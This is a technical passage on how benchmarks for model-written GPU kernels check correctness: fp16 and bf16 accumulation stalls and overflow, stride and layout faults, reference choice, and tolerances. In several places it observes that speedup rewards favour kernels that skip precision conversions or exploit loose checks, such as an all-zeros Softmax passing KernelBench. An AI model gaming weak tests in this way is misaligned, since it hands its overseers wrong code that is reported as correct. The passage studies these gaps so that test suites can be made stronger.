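Suppose a kernel sums a row of 10,000 ones by adding them one at a time to a running total in fp16. When the total reaches 2,048, the next number that fp16 can hold is 2,050. The true sum, 2,049, lies halfway between them and rounds to 2,048 under the rule for ties, so the total stops growing. The same thing happens at 256 in bf16 and at 16,777,216 in fp32. The kernel therefore returns 10,000 in fp32, 2,048 in fp16 and 256 in bf16.

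GPU kernels usually split a sum across threads, which can hide the stall. If 1,024 threads share the 10,000 ones, each thread's total is only 9 or 10, and combining these totals in pairs gives nearly the right answer. No thread's total stalls until the row contains more than about two million ones in fp16, or 262,144 in bf16. A test at one moderate length can therefore miss a stall that appears in longer rows.

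### A total too large for fp16

The norm of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared elements. If a vector has 656 elements and each one is 10, every square is 100 and the squares add up to 65,600. That is just above fp16's largest value, although the norm itself, 256, fits easily. What a 16-bit kernel returns depends on the order in which it adds. The results below come from rounding after every addition:

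| How the kernel adds the squares | Total | Norm |
|---|---|---|
| fp32, in either order | 65,600 | 256 |
| fp16, one running total | 63,328 | 252 |
| fp16, 16 partial totals combined in pairs | Infinity | Infinity |
| bf16, one running total | 32,768 | 181 |
| bf16, 16 partial totals combined in pairs | 63,744 | 252 |

Each of the 16 partial totals covers 41 squares and comes to 4,100. Combining them in pairs gives 8,200, then 16,400, then 32,800, and the last step overflows. The fp16 running total doesn't overflow, because once it is large, adding 100 raises it by only 96. It ends below the limit with a plausible but wrong answer. The bf16 running total stops at 32,768 because the next bf16 number is 33,024 and adding 100 gets less than halfway there, so the result rounds back down.

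All of these kernels are correct in fp32 on this input. A test that checked only for infinities would catch one of the four 16-bit failures.

### Keeping the total in a wider format

A kernel avoids both faults if it converts each element to fp32 before squaring it, keeps the total in fp32 and rounds only the final result to 16 bits. The conversion has to come first because the square of 300 overflows to infinity in fp16 and stays infinite when converted to fp32. A layer-normalization kernel printed in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* converts each input to PyTorch's accumulation type, which is fp32 for 16-bit inputs, before squaring it.

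If converting fp16 values to a wider type before summing takes any time, a speedup reward favors the kernel that skips the conversion, unless the tests include sums that need it. Running an existing test in fp16 may not catch the omission. In KernelBench's Softmax task, the exponentials in a row add up to about 676,000, so a kernel that adds them in fp16 overflows to infinity. It then divides every exponential by infinity and returns zeros, which pass this test in both fp16 and fp32.

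A short row with one large value is a better test. In fp16, exp(x) overflows when x exceeds about 11.1, compared with 88.7 in fp32 and bf16. An fp16 Softmax kernel that neither converts to a wider type nor subtracts the row's maximum therefore returns NaN on a row that contains a 12.

### Integers and booleans

Integers don't round, but they wrap around when they exceed their range. The Softmax matrix in v0.1 has 1.6 billion elements, few enough to count with a 32-bit integer, which goes up to about 2.1 billion. But the last element is 6.4 billion bytes from the start, so if a kernel computes that offset in 32 bits, the offset wraps around and the kernel reads from the wrong place. With booleans, PyTorch sums True, True and False to 2, while a kernel that stores the total as a boolean returns True.

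Most of the integer errors that researchers report in model-written kernels stop the kernel from running, so any test catches them. *KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested model-written Triton kernels for 210 operators on an NVIDIA chip and for 110 of those operators on six hardware platforms. On chips from Moore Threads, its logs contain 288 records of the software rejecting code that mixed 32-bit and 64-bit integers. On Iluvatar CoreX chips, at least 10 of the 110 operators ran into a missing function, an unsupported language feature or an unsupported dtype, which any test would also catch.

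A format mismatch can also produce wrong results without an error. If a kernel expects fp32 but receives fp16 data through a raw memory address, it reads each pair of neighboring numbers as one, so two fp16 values of 1.0 become about 0.0078. If the kernel requests the data through PyTorch's typed C++ functions, PyTorch raises an error instead.

### Reading a tensor in the wrong order

The 2 × 3 tensor from the first section, with rows 1, −2, 3 and 4, 5, −6, shows what happens when a kernel ignores strides. Its transposed view has strides (1, 3), so the element in row i and column j is at position i × 1 + j × 3, counting from zero. A kernel that ignores strides treats a tensor of shape (3, 2) as if it had strides (2, 1) and reads position i × 2 + j instead.

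| Row of the transposed view | Correct elements | Correct sum | Elements the kernel reads | Its sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 4 | 5 | 1, −2 | −1 |
| 1 | −2, 5 | 3 | 3, 4 | 7 |
| 2 | 3, −6 | −3 | 5, −6 | −1 |

A test on a transposed tensor doesn't always catch this kernel. If the task is to add up the whole tensor, the order of the elements makes no difference and both versions return 5. A ReLU kernel can also pass, because PyTorch's `empty_like` gives a new tensor the same strides as a transposed input. A kernel that processes both tensors in memory order then puts every result in the right place.

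A kernel that ignores the memory layout can return the wrong sum when a view has gaps. Suppose the first two columns of a 2×3 tensor, stored row by row, contain 1, −2, 4 and 5, which add up to 8. A kernel that reads four consecutive numbers from memory gets 1, −2, 3 and 4, which add up to 6, because it includes the 3 from the third column and misses the 5. A test suite therefore needs views both with and without gaps.

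### Five layouts to test

| Layout | Example from the 2 × 3 tensor | Fault it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Transposed | Shape (3, 2), strides (1, 3) | The kernel reads elements in the wrong order |
| Sliced with gaps | First two columns, strides (3, 1) | The kernel reads elements outside the view |
| Broadcast | First row repeated twice, strides (0, 1) | The kernel reads past the real data |
| Offset start | Second row alone, starting at position 3 | The kernel starts at the beginning of the memory block, or loads from a misaligned address |
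| Overlapping input and output | A row that the kernel overwrites with its result | The kernel reads a value it has already replaced |

In the broadcast case, PyTorch repeats a row without copying it by setting the stride to 0. The result has six elements, but they occupy only three places in memory. A kernel that reads six consecutive values returns 4, 5, −6 as the second copy. If the memory block held only the first row, the kernel would read past the end of the block.

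An offset start can break a kernel that loads four fp32 numbers at once, because such a load needs an address that is a multiple of 16 bytes and the second row starts 12 bytes into the block. Zhang and colleagues count aligned loads as a legitimate way to specialize a kernel, so whether this failure is a bug depends on the input contract.

Overlap between input and output memory matters when an output depends on more than one input element. Suppose a kernel subtracts from each element the one before it and leaves the first unchanged. For the row 1, −2, 3, the correct result is 1, −3, 5. If the kernel overwrites its input from left to right, it computes the last element as 3 − (−3) = 6. With parallel threads, the result depends on the order in which they read and write.

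If the gaps in a tensor's memory layout are filled with NaN, a kernel that reads them by mistake usually returns NaN instead of a plausible number. Transposed tensors have no gaps, so their tests need short rows and clearly different values. Otherwise, the output may stay within the tolerance even if the kernel mixes up the order of the elements.

Most layout faults are easy to fix. PyTorch's `contiguous()` returns a tensor unchanged if its elements are already in order and otherwise copies them into order. A kernel's Python wrapper can handle transposed, sliced and broadcast inputs by calling it before launching the GPU code. The call takes almost no time on the contiguous input that the harness times, so it barely affects the speedup. It doesn't help with misaligned addresses or overlapping outputs.

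### PyTorch's own operator tests

PyTorch's developers keep a database with an entry for each operator. The entry lists the dtypes the operator supports and includes a function that generates sample inputs. Test functions use these entries, so one test can cover hundreds of operators. Some tests use only a few of the supported dtypes. One that runs each operator on several GPUs uses only fp32 and 64-bit integers. Another, which compares CPU and GPU results for operators without a NumPy counterpart, uses a single dtype that both devices support.

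The layout test came with a change to the library's code, PyTorch's *Adds reference vs. noncontiguous OpInfo test (#67434)*. It works in four steps:

1. The test takes a sample input from the database.
2. It makes a non-contiguous version with the same values.
3. It runs the operator on both versions, forward and backward.
4. It compares the two outputs and the two sets of gradients.

This test needs no outside reference because it compares the operator's result with its own result on contiguous data. It can't catch an operator that is wrong in the same way on both versions of the data, so a harness still needs to compare results with a trusted implementation.

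While adding the test, the developers found and corrected many sample inputs that wrongly reused tensors. Reused tensors can weaken a test. If a subtraction test passes the same tensor as both arguments, a kernel that computes b − a instead of a − b still returns the correct zeros.

The change also removed the need to write non-contiguous samples by hand, since the test converts ordinary ones. A kernel benchmark that borrows only the samples may therefore get mostly contiguous inputs, and has to add the conversion itself. This matters for Meta PyTorch's *BackendBench*, in which models or people write replacements for PyTorch's core operators. It checks them with PyTorch's operator database and a second test suite called FACTO. Its developers suggest that a kernel that passes is probably correct enough to merge into PyTorch, but for layouts this is true only if the check includes the conversion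 as well as the samples.

### TorchMorph's layout tests

*TorchMorph* (Zhao, 2026) describes a smaller library whose tests illustrate differential testing over layouts. The library has 22 GPU operators for image processing and related tasks, with a suite of 78 test functions. One operator, erosion, replaces each pixel with the smallest value in its neighborhood. The tests use SciPy as the reference, a widely used Python library that does the same computations on the CPU.

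Neighborhood operators depend heavily on strides. Before launching the erosion kernel, TorchMorph's host code converts each neighbor's offset into a number of steps in memory. The neighbor below an element is three steps away in the 2 × 3 tensor but one step away in the transposed view. A kernel that assumed the view was contiguous would take two steps, so it would read 3 instead of −2 as the neighbor below the 1.

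Zhao's tests compare every operator with its reference element by element, on two-dimensional, three-dimensional and larger inputs, in batches, and on transposed and other non-contiguous layouts. The reference processes the batch one sample at a time, using the same array that the GPU receives, so a batching mistake in the kernel can't also appear in the reference. Other tests solve one problem in several ways, such as in fp32 and fp64 or on the CPU and GPU, and check that the answers agree.

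About a quarter of the suite checks that the library rejects invalid input. It must raise an error if a tensor has more than eight spatial dimensions, the output has the wrong shape or the data isn't on the GPU.

TorchMorph matched SciPy exactly on black-and-white images and on two simplified distance measures. Elsewhere the largest error was below 0.000002. The suite runs on a real GPU whenever a developer submits a change. The image kernels compute in fp32, so these tests don't cover 16-bit formats. The paper shows how to build layout tests, but Zhao doesn't report any bugs they caught.

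### What published suites leave out

| Suite | Number formats | Memory layouts |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench | One per task | Contiguous |
| Zhang and colleagues | fp32, with a separate bf16 evaluation | Contiguous |
| Sarkar | fp32 and fp16 | Contiguous in practice |
| Zhao | fp32, with a cross-check against fp64 | Transposed and other non-contiguous layouts |
| Zang and colleagues | fp32, fp16 and bf16 | Transposed and with gaps |

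*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* criticizes KernelBench for not testing non-contiguous tensors. The paper's example is a normalization kernel with a suspected threading fault, so it identifies a gap in the tests but doesn't show a layout bug that passed them.

Sarkar's tool, gpuemu, has the same gap in a less obvious place. Its input generator can vary strides, but the Python client that passes the inputs to the kernel unpacks every tensor as contiguous, so the kernel never receives the layout that the generator chose. Sarkar states this, but a reader who looked only at the generator would think that the tool tests layouts.

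gpuemu also substitutes fp16 for bf16, because NumPy has no bf16 type. The norm example shows why this doesn't work. With partial totals, the fp16 kernel overflows on an input where the bf16 kernel returns 252. With a running total, fp16 is off by about 2% and bf16 by 29%. The substitute can reject a kernel for an overflow that can't happen in bf16, and it can accept one that loses far too much precision there.

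Zhang and colleagues ran KernelBench in bf16 with a looser tolerance. On Level 2, GPT-5.5's kernels averaged 1.63 times the speed of PyTorch, compared with 0.85 times the speed of the faster baseline in fp32. The data type therefore affects the score as well as the kernel's correctness. Zhang and colleagues tested only contiguous inputs.

KernelGenBench comes closest to closing the gap. Zang and colleagues tell the model in the prompt to handle non-contiguous tensors, and they count a kernel as correct only if it passes every test case. They also treat an operator and its in-place version, such as `abs` and `abs_`, as separate tasks. The Softmax test has 18 cases, covering every combination of three shapes, three dtypes (fp16, fp32 and bf16) and two choices of the dimension to normalize.

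Their list of layouts has 15 pairs of shape and strides. Seven are contiguous, three have gaps, four are transposed and one is an irregular five-dimensional tensor. Six of the eight non-contiguous entries can expose a kernel that ignores strides. The other two are a single element with a stride of 2 and a transposed tensor with 1,024 rows and one column, whose elements lie in order anyway.

None of the 15 entries has a stride of 0, so the list doesn't cover broadcasting. It also gives no starting offsets. The five-dimensional entry contains some overlap, perhaps by accident. Its strides are (1, 10000, 23, 399, 1024), so the elements at positions (7, 0, 2, 5, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 0, 2) are both 2,048 steps from the start.

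The Softmax cases don't vary the memory layout. Normalizing a 4,096 × 256 matrix along its first dimension tests some stride arithmetic, because the kernel has to step 256 elements at a time, but a kernel could compute that step from the shape and still fail on a transposed input. The longest sum in these cases has 4,096 terms. If the inputs lie between 0 and 1, the exponentials add up to about 7,000, so a kernel can keep this sum in fp16 without overflow.

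Zang and colleagues report one pass rate per system across all shapes, dtypes and layouts, so the results don't show how many kernels failed a layout test. They do show that models can pass tests this broad. On the 110 PyTorch operators, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 39% with a single attempt and no feedback. As an agent that could run the tests and fix its code for up to 30 minutes, it passed 92%. Those kernels averaged 0.86 times the speed of PyTorch's own.

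## What should the output be compared with, and how closely?

A test suite can cover every shape, layout and number format and still accept wrong kernels, or reject correct ones, if its reference or its tolerance is poor. A harness can compare a kernel's output with the result from PyTorch, another library, or a slower calculation in a more precise format, or it can check a mathematical property that every correct output has.

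### PyTorch on the same GPU

KernelBench compares the kernel's output with that of the task's PyTorch code, run on the same GPU and in the same dtype. This takes little compute and suits the purpose because the kernel is meant to replace that code. But PyTorch's output also contains rounding errors, and in a 16-bit format they can be larger than the kernel's.

*Beyond atol and rtol* (Shi, 2026) gives an example from Liger-Kernel, a library of Triton kernels for training language models. One element of a bf16 RMSNorm gradient should be about 0.00146491. Liger's kernel returned 0.00146484, while PyTorch's bf16 version returned 0.0018158, which is 24% too high. Yet PyTorch's comparison function, `assert_close`, flagged the Liger kernel as wrong. At its default settings, `assert_close` rejected 24% of 1,680 runs of correct Liger kernels and all 480 runs of two correct kernels from vLLM, a library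 for serving language models.

A reference computed in the same dtype can't reveal an error that it shares with the kernel. GPT-5.5's group normalization, for example, used an unstable formula for the variance. If PyTorch used the same formula, the two outputs could agree closely on inputs where both were badly wrong.

### A more precise reference

A Python script computes Sarkar's reference for each operator in fp64, which avoids most rounding error. Even for a sum of a million positive terms, the worst possible error in fp64 is about one part in ten billion.

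The script is the weak point because any mistake in it becomes part of the standard for correct output, and Sarkar does not claim that it matches the behavior of PyTorch or any other library. In Shi's study, an early reference treated a product as fp32 when the kernel computed it in bf16, so it rejected correct kernels until an audit found the mistake. Running the task's own PyTorch code in fp64 would avoid rewriting the operator, but it takes more memory. The input to v0.1's Softmax alone would fill about 13 GB.

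The designer of a test harness has to decide whether a kernel should be close to the exact result or to the output of a particular program, because users don't always want the most accurate answer. Liger's kernel for the GEGLU activation function was more accurate than the version in Hugging Face's library, and Liger's developers added an extra rounding step to match Hugging Face. The kernel passes Shi's fp64 check with or without that step.

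### A second implementation

Zhao's comparison with SciPy is useful because independent code is unlikely to contain the same indexing mistake as the kernel. But two programs can still be based on the same misreading of the task. If Kimi K2.6 had also written the reference for its hinge-loss kernel, it might have matched the targets to rows instead of columns in both.

Sarkar (2026) points out in *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels* that a new Triton kernel may have no counterpart on another platform. And when two implementations disagree, the comparison doesn't show which one is wrong.

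### Properties that need no reference

Softmax rows sum to 1, and adding the same number to every input in a row leaves the output unchanged. A harness can check both properties without knowing the right answer. This is how they apply to several kernels, assuming that any position a kernel doesn't write holds zero:

| Softmax kernel | Do rows sum to 1? | Unchanged when a constant is added? |
|---|---|---|
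| Correct | Yes | Yes |
| Writes zeros everywhere | No, 0 | Yes |
| Writes only half of each row | No, about 0.5 on long rows | Yes |
| Fills empty slots with 0, row of three zeros | No, 0.75 | No |
| Writes 1/N everywhere in a row of N | Yes | Yes |
| Moves every value one place right and the last to the front | Yes | Yes |

The row sum check catches the all-zeros kernel at the same shape and on the same inputs where that kernel passes KernelBench's check. The last two kernels are wrong but pass both checks.

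Adding ln 2 (about 0.69) to one Softmax input should double its output relative to the others in the row, and checking this catches both remaining kernels. Correct ratios and a correct row sum together define Softmax completely, but most operators have no such convenient set of checks. For example, a convolution without a bias term should return twice the output for twice the input, but a kernel that skips half of the weights also passes that check.

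Rounding affects these checks too. Near 100, bf16 numbers are 0.5 apart, so adding 100 to inputs of 0.3 and 0.6 gives 100.5 for both. A correct kernel would then fail the second check.

*A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* argues for checking first for failures that are wrong at any tolerance. These include crashing, overwriting a shared buffer, replacing NaN with a finite number and returning a different answer on each run. The last check is too strict for some kernels. As Martínez and Sorensen explain, a GPU may add the terms of a sum in a different order each time, so a correct kernel's output can vary in its last digits.

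### Correct kernels that KernelBench rejected

In their audit of v0.1, Martínez and Sorensen also found that KernelBench rejects some correct kernels. Problem 4 of Level 1 multiplies a matrix by a vector, and each output element is a sum of 1,048,576 products. KernelBench rejected the textbook kernel, which adds the products one at a time from left to right, because its output differed from PyTorch's by up to 53.5.

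They then changed only the addition, switching to *Kahan summation* (also called compensated summation), which tracks the digits that each addition loses and puts them back in the next one. The difference fell to about 0.03, and the kernel passed.

The product of two uniform random numbers between 0 and 1 averages ¼, so a million of them add up to about 262,000, far more than the order-one outputs Martínez and Sorensen describe. Near that value, neighboring fp32 numbers are up to 0.03 apart, so the compensated kernel agreed with PyTorch almost to the last digit. The textbook kernel was off by about 0.02%, roughly twice what v0.1 allows. PyTorch's result was probably closer to the truth than the textbook kernel's, since the compensated kernel adds more accurately and agreed with PyTorch, though Martínez and Sorensen write that nobody can know in advance which of the two is closer.

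In the second case, five Triton kernels for matrix multiplication (problems 1, 2, 7, 8 and 9) fail at a tolerance of 0.0001 and pass at 0.001. The smallest tolerances at which they pass are between 0.00073 and 0.00092. They fail because Triton by default uses TF32 for fp32 matrix products on recent NVIDIA GPUs, and TF32 keeps only 10 of the 23 mantissa bits of each input before multiplying. When one setting is changed to request full fp32 precision, all five kernels pass but run much slower.

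If TF32 rounded up as often as down, the errors in thousands of products would mostly cancel. Dropping the extra bits would make a product of two uniform random matrices about 0.065% too small, which is close to what Martínez and Sorensen measured.

They regard the TF32 kernels as correct under a different, equally defensible precision standard. With a speedup reward, a tolerance of 0.001 rewards the model for using TF32, while a tolerance of 0.0001 rules it out. If the harness also runs the reference in TF32, both outputs lose the same digits and the comparison can't detect the loss.

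### How far apart two correct sums can be

Rounding a number to the nearest value that a format can hold changes it by a fraction of at most u, the *unit roundoff*. It is 2⁻²⁴ (about 0.00000006) for fp32, 2⁻¹¹ (0.0005) for fp16 and 2⁻⁸ (0.004) for bf16. Adding n numbers from left to right takes n − 1 additions. Each one rounds the running total, which is never much larger than the sum of the absolute values of the terms. Ignoring tiny terms in u², this gives the standard bound for recursive summation:

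|computed sum − exact sum| ≤ (n − 1) · u · (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|)

For a matrix product, each xᵢ is itself a rounded product, and n replaces n − 1. The bound assumes that every rounding error is as large as possible and points the same way. If the errors are random in sign, they partly cancel, and Shi cites work showing that the total then grows with √n instead of n. For positive terms, the two estimates give these relative errors:

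| Terms | fp32, worst case | fp32, random errors | bf16, worst case | bf16, random errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.00000095 | 0.00000024 | 0.06 | 0.016 |
| 4,096 | 0.00024 | 0.0000038 | Over 1 | 0.25 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.06 | 0.00006 | Over 1 | Over 1 |

A tolerance of 0.0001 is about 400 times the random-error estimate for 16 terms in fp32, but less than twice the estimate for a million terms. In bf16, the same tolerance is smaller than the error from a single rounding.

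A relative tolerance grows with the result, but rounding error grows with the sum of the terms' absolute values. With inputs between −1 and 1, a sum of 4,096 products typically has a magnitude of about 21, while the absolute values add up to about 1,024. Its relative error can therefore be about 50 times that of a sum of positive products, and larger still for outputs near zero.

For the matrix-vector product, the worst-case bound is about 16,000 and the random-error estimate is about 16, yet the measured difference was 53.5 because the errors were biased downward. Once the running total passes 131,072, fp32 can hold only multiples of 1/64, so a product smaller than 1/128 adds nothing. Many products of two uniform numbers are that small. For uniform inputs, I estimate an average shortfall of about 40 per output, with random variation of a few units, which is consistent with a largest difference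 of 53.5 over many outputs.

### The settings in use

Work that followed KernelBench uses very different tolerances. *MultiKernelBench* (2025), which covers several hardware platforms, kept KernelBench's original tolerance of 0.01, partly to allow optimizations with bf16 or 8-bit numbers. *MKEvolve* (Yoo, Saha and colleagues, 2026), a system that builds large kernels from smaller ones, uses the stricter fp32 setting.

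| Test | Dtype | Absolute | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, first version | All | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| KernelBench, later code | fp32 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| KernelBench, later code | fp16, bf16 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| *MultiKernelBench* | All | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Zhang and colleagues | fp32 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Zhang and colleagues | bf16 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Yoo and colleagues | fp32 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
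| Zang and colleagues | fp32 | 0.0001 × reduction size | 0.00001 |
| Zang and colleagues | fp16 | 0.0001 × reduction size | 0.001 |
| Zang and colleagues | bf16 | 0.0001 × reduction size | 0.016 |
| PyTorch's `assert_close` | fp32 | 0.00001 | 0.0000013 |
| PyTorch's `assert_close` | fp16 | 0.00001 | 0.001 |
| PyTorch's `assert_close` | bf16 | 0.00001 | 0.016 |

Sarkar's calibration preprint gives KernelBench's setting as 0.00001 absolute and 0.01 relative, which matches none of the other accounts.

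The rule used by Zang and colleagues accounts for the number of terms but not their size. The reduction size is 1 for operations such as Softmax and the mean. If the reduction size is 4,096 for a sum of 4,096 elements, the absolute tolerance is 0.41, so a kernel that returned zero would pass whenever the inputs averaged 0.0001.

Some tests judge the output as a whole. *CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for kernels on neural processing units, compares the output with an fp64 reference. For fp32 outputs, the mean relative error must stay below about 0.00012, and no element's relative error may exceed ten times that. Integer outputs must normally match exactly. Relative error is misleading near zero, as noted in the benchmark's description. If the exact result is 0.00000001, a correct fp16 kernel returns 0, which is a relative error of 100%.

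For quantization tasks, which convert numbers to a smaller format, *KernelBenchX* (2026) sets limits on three measures computed over the whole tensor. Depending on the task, the cosine similarity must be at least 0.90 to 0.95 and the relative error in total absolute value at most 0.05 to 0.10. The strictest limit on root-mean-square error is 0.10. Such measures can hide a local fault. If outputs follow a standard normal distribution, a kernel that writes zeros in one row out of 200 passes all three limits.

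### What a stricter setting does to the score

Zhang and colleagues tested seven models at both 0.001 and 0.0001. On Level 1, four of them scored as follows:

| Model | Correct at 0.001 | Correct at 0.0001 | Speedup at 0.001 | Speedup at 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 83% | 0.90 | 1.25 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96% | 72% | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95% | 71% | 0.46 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 83% | 0.85 | 0.85 |

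The average speedup rose at the stricter setting because the average covers only problems with a correct kernel, and the stricter setting removed mostly slow kernels. Zhang and colleagues attribute the removals to large reductions such as LayerNorm, BatchNorm and Softmax, whose ordinary rounding error comes close to 0.0001. That explanation is odd for Softmax, since even an output of zeros passes at 0.0001 on v0.1's long rows.

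They chose a tolerance of 0.001 because they expect an error of about 0.00012 for a million terms, rising toward 0.0006 when a kernel chains several steps. The first figure should be 0.00006, because they used a unit roundoff twice the correct size for fp32. The textbook matrix-vector product still supports their choice, because its error was 0.0002, above the stricter tolerance of 0.0001. But the comparison of pass rates can't show how many of the kernels rejected at 0.0001 had real mistakes.

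Loose tolerances have hidden real bugs. Shi describes a vLLM test that set both tolerances to 0.5 for Mamba2, a kind of language model that processes text in chunks. The kernel used a wrong memory offset and corrupted its output whenever a sequence with a saved state began partway through a chunk. The test missed the bug partly because of the loose tolerances and partly because it checked only one slice of the output. The fix cut the tolerances to between 0.005 and 0.01. From the histories of 11 open-source kernel libraries, Shi estimates that developers loosened tolerances about 2.5 times as often as they tightened them.

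### Errors in units in the last place

One *unit in the last place* (ULP) is the gap between a number and the next one that the format can hold. A limit of 4 ULP therefore adapts to both the dtype and the magnitude of the output value, which suits operations such as GELU that compute each output from a single input.

ULP error works less well for sums. The textbook matrix-vector kernel is off by at least 1,700 ULP, although its relative error is only 0.02%. When large terms cancel, the ULP count becomes meaningless. In the earlier example with 10,000,000, one correct kernel returns 0 and another returns 0.4, which are about a billion ULP apart in fp32. Sarkar's tool records the mean and largest ULP error of every test but uses an absolute tolerance to decide whether the kernel passes.

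### Limits measured on trusted kernels

Sarkar's calibration sets a separate absolute tolerance for each operator and dtype:

1. Run a trusted kernel on many inputs and record the largest error in each output, measured against the fp64 reference.
2. Find the value that 95% of these errors stay below.
3. Multiply it by 1.5 and use the result for every kernel that implements the operator.

The new limits were much tighter than the ones Sarkar had picked by hand:

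| Operator and dtype | Hand-picked | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, fp16 | 0.05 | 0.000023 |
| Matrix multiplication, fp32 | 0.05 | 0.00092 |
| GELU, fp32 | 0.0001 | 0.0000007 |
| LayerNorm, fp32 | 0.0001 | 0.000014 |

In 2,467 tests of seven kernels with planted bugs, the calibrated limits raised the failure rate from 73.2% to 82.4%. Much of the gain came from Softmax kernels that handle empty slots incorrectly. The fp16 version that fills empty slots with 0 failed 28% of its tests before calibration and 66% after. The fp16 GELU kernel missing its factor of ½ failed 96% of its tests both before and after. Calibration also raised the number of false rejects from 0 to 20 in 1,882 tests of correct kernels.

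The false-reject rate would probably be higher than 1.1% on new inputs, because Sarkar used a single GPU model and left validation on separate runs for later. Some of the limits can also reject a correct kernel that rounds differently. From 1/32 upward, neighboring fp16 numbers are further apart than the attention limit of 0.000023, so an attention output in that range has to match the rounded reference exactly.

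Shi applied the same method to other libraries, calibrating the limits on some runs and testing them on later ones. With PyTorch as the reference, the limits rejected 31% to 41% of runs of correct kernels, and 90% to 100% on inputs chosen to make normalization unstable. The PyTorch reference explains only part of this, since variants of the method, some with an fp64 reference, still rejected 23% to 54%.

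### A separate limit for each output element

A tolerance calibrated on one set of inputs can fail on another because the allowable error depends on the input as well as on the operator and dtype. In Shi's simulations, correct bf16 kernels for the gradient of RMSNorm needed a tolerance of 0.00625 on normally distributed inputs but 0.125 on rows with values so small that the constant added to the denominator mattered.

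Shi's tool, numoracle, calculates an error limit for every output element. The tester writes the operator's formula and specifies the number format the kernel should use for each step. The tool computes the result in fp64 and tracks how much error each rounding could add for that input. It assumes no particular order of addition, so it doesn't penalize a kernel for adding in a different order from PyTorch.

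In the main experiments, numoracle rejected none of 33,960 runs of correct kernels and caught 116 of 124 planted mistakes. Four fixed-tolerance rules each caught between 59 and 83. Shi tried 400 ways of tuning tolerances on the Liger kernels. Those that wrongly rejected at most 1% of runs in every group of inputs caught at most 31 of 53 mistakes, while numoracle caught 50. Numoracle's advantage on the other two libraries was smaller and could be due to chance. Checking one kernel call took about 80 times as long as the call, but that was only 5 to 14 milliseconds on the faster GPU.

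The method needs a specification of the number formats a kernel may use, which KernelBench's tasks don't contain. A kernel that uses TF32, or stores partial sums in bf16, would pass only if the specification allows it. The benchmark would have to set the formats in the task, because a speedup reward would favor the least precise ones if the model could choose.

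## How wide are the tests in systems that train on speedup?

Published training systems use much narrower tests than those described so far. *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on 180 KernelBench tasks, and Li and colleagues also trained CUDA-L1 on KernelBench. *Dr. Kernel* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained models to write Triton kernels. *CUDA Agent* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) built 6,000 training tasks from PyTorch operators. *Toward Better HIP Kernel Generation for AMD GPUs* (Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, 2026) trained a small model to write kernels in HIP, AMD's counterpart to CUDA.

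All five systems run their correctness check during training. A kernel that fails gets no reward, or −1 in CUDA Agent, and a kernel that passes gets a higher reward if it is faster.

| System | Inputs per kernel | Shapes | Dtypes | Values | Tolerance | Check runs during training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kevin | Several, number not stated | One per task | Not stated | Random, distribution not stated | Not stated | Yes |
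| CUDA-L1 | 1,000 | One per task | Not stated | Random, distribution not stated | Not stated | Yes |
| Dr. Kernel | Several, number not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Random, distribution not stated | KernelBench's, value not stated | Yes |
| CUDA Agent | 5 | One per task | fp32 in the printed examples | Normal in the printed examples | KernelBench's, value not stated | Yes |
| HIP project | Several seeds, number not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Yes |

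"Not stated" means that the system's account of its check gives no value, although the system's code may contain one. The accounts don't mention running a kernel with a second shape, dtype or memory layout. The HIP project varies tensor shapes between training tasks, but that doesn't test any one kernel at more than one size.

The missing tolerances can decide whether a kernel counts as correct. Baronio and colleagues print a kernel that passed their check on the model's first attempt, for a task that applies a convolution, tanh, a clamp and GELU. The reference uses PyTorch's exact GELU, while the kernel uses a common approximation. The tanh keeps GELU's inputs between −1 and 1. Near −1, exact GELU gives −0.15866 and the approximation gives −0.15881, a difference of 0.00015. That is well within KernelBench's first tolerance, but the later fp32 setting allows only 0.00012 there. If the clamp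 lets such values through, the kernel passes under the first setting and fails under the later one.

### What the 31% overestimate measures

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, which Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) published at the NeurIPS conference, reports that KernelBench overestimates correctness on Level 1 by 31%. The researchers made their tests in four steps:

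1. They sampled three generated kernels for each Level 1 task.
2. They asked o3-mini, an OpenAI model, to look for flaws in these kernels and write a test case for each flaw.
3. They checked the test cases by hand.
4. They ran the test cases on all the kernels that Lange and colleagues had generated.

The description of the experiment doesn't give the correctness rates before and after, or explain what the 31% is a percentage of. If KernelBench had accepted 80 of every 100 kernels, the figure could mean any of these:

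| Reading of "overestimated by 31%" | Correct kernels per 100 |
|---|---|
| The rate is 31 percentage points too high | 49 |
| The rate is 31% higher than the true rate | 61 |
| 31% of the accepted kernels are wrong | 55 |

The figure could also be too low, because tests based on three kernels per task can miss a flaw that appears only in a fourth, or too high, because the researchers count fixed-size kernels as wrong. They give no error bars, saying their results are deterministic, but a different sample of kernels or a model other than o3-mini would have produced different tests.

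There is also reason to doubt the paper's diagnosis of the one faulty kernel it prints. The kernel performs layer normalization, with each thread adding up part of a row and storing the result in shared memory. The paper says it reads uninitialized memory when there are more threads than elements. In the printed code, however, every thread starts its sum at zero and stores it. With 4 elements and 8 threads, the last four threads store zeros, and the total is still right. The code has a different weakness: it combines the partial sums by repeatedly halving the number of threads, which loses some sums if that number isn't a power of two. With six threads, the third and sixth threads' sums never reach the total. To expose this, a test needs an unusual thread count rather than a short row.

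Other wide tests have produced smaller numbers, though they count different things. The hidden inputs in *KernelBench-Verified* affected 11.6% of problems, and Biberstein and colleagues' solver found faults in 8.6% of accepted Level 2 kernels. The 31% is also for kernels from an early system that searched for fast code, so it may not apply to models trained on a speedup reward.

### What a thousand inputs add

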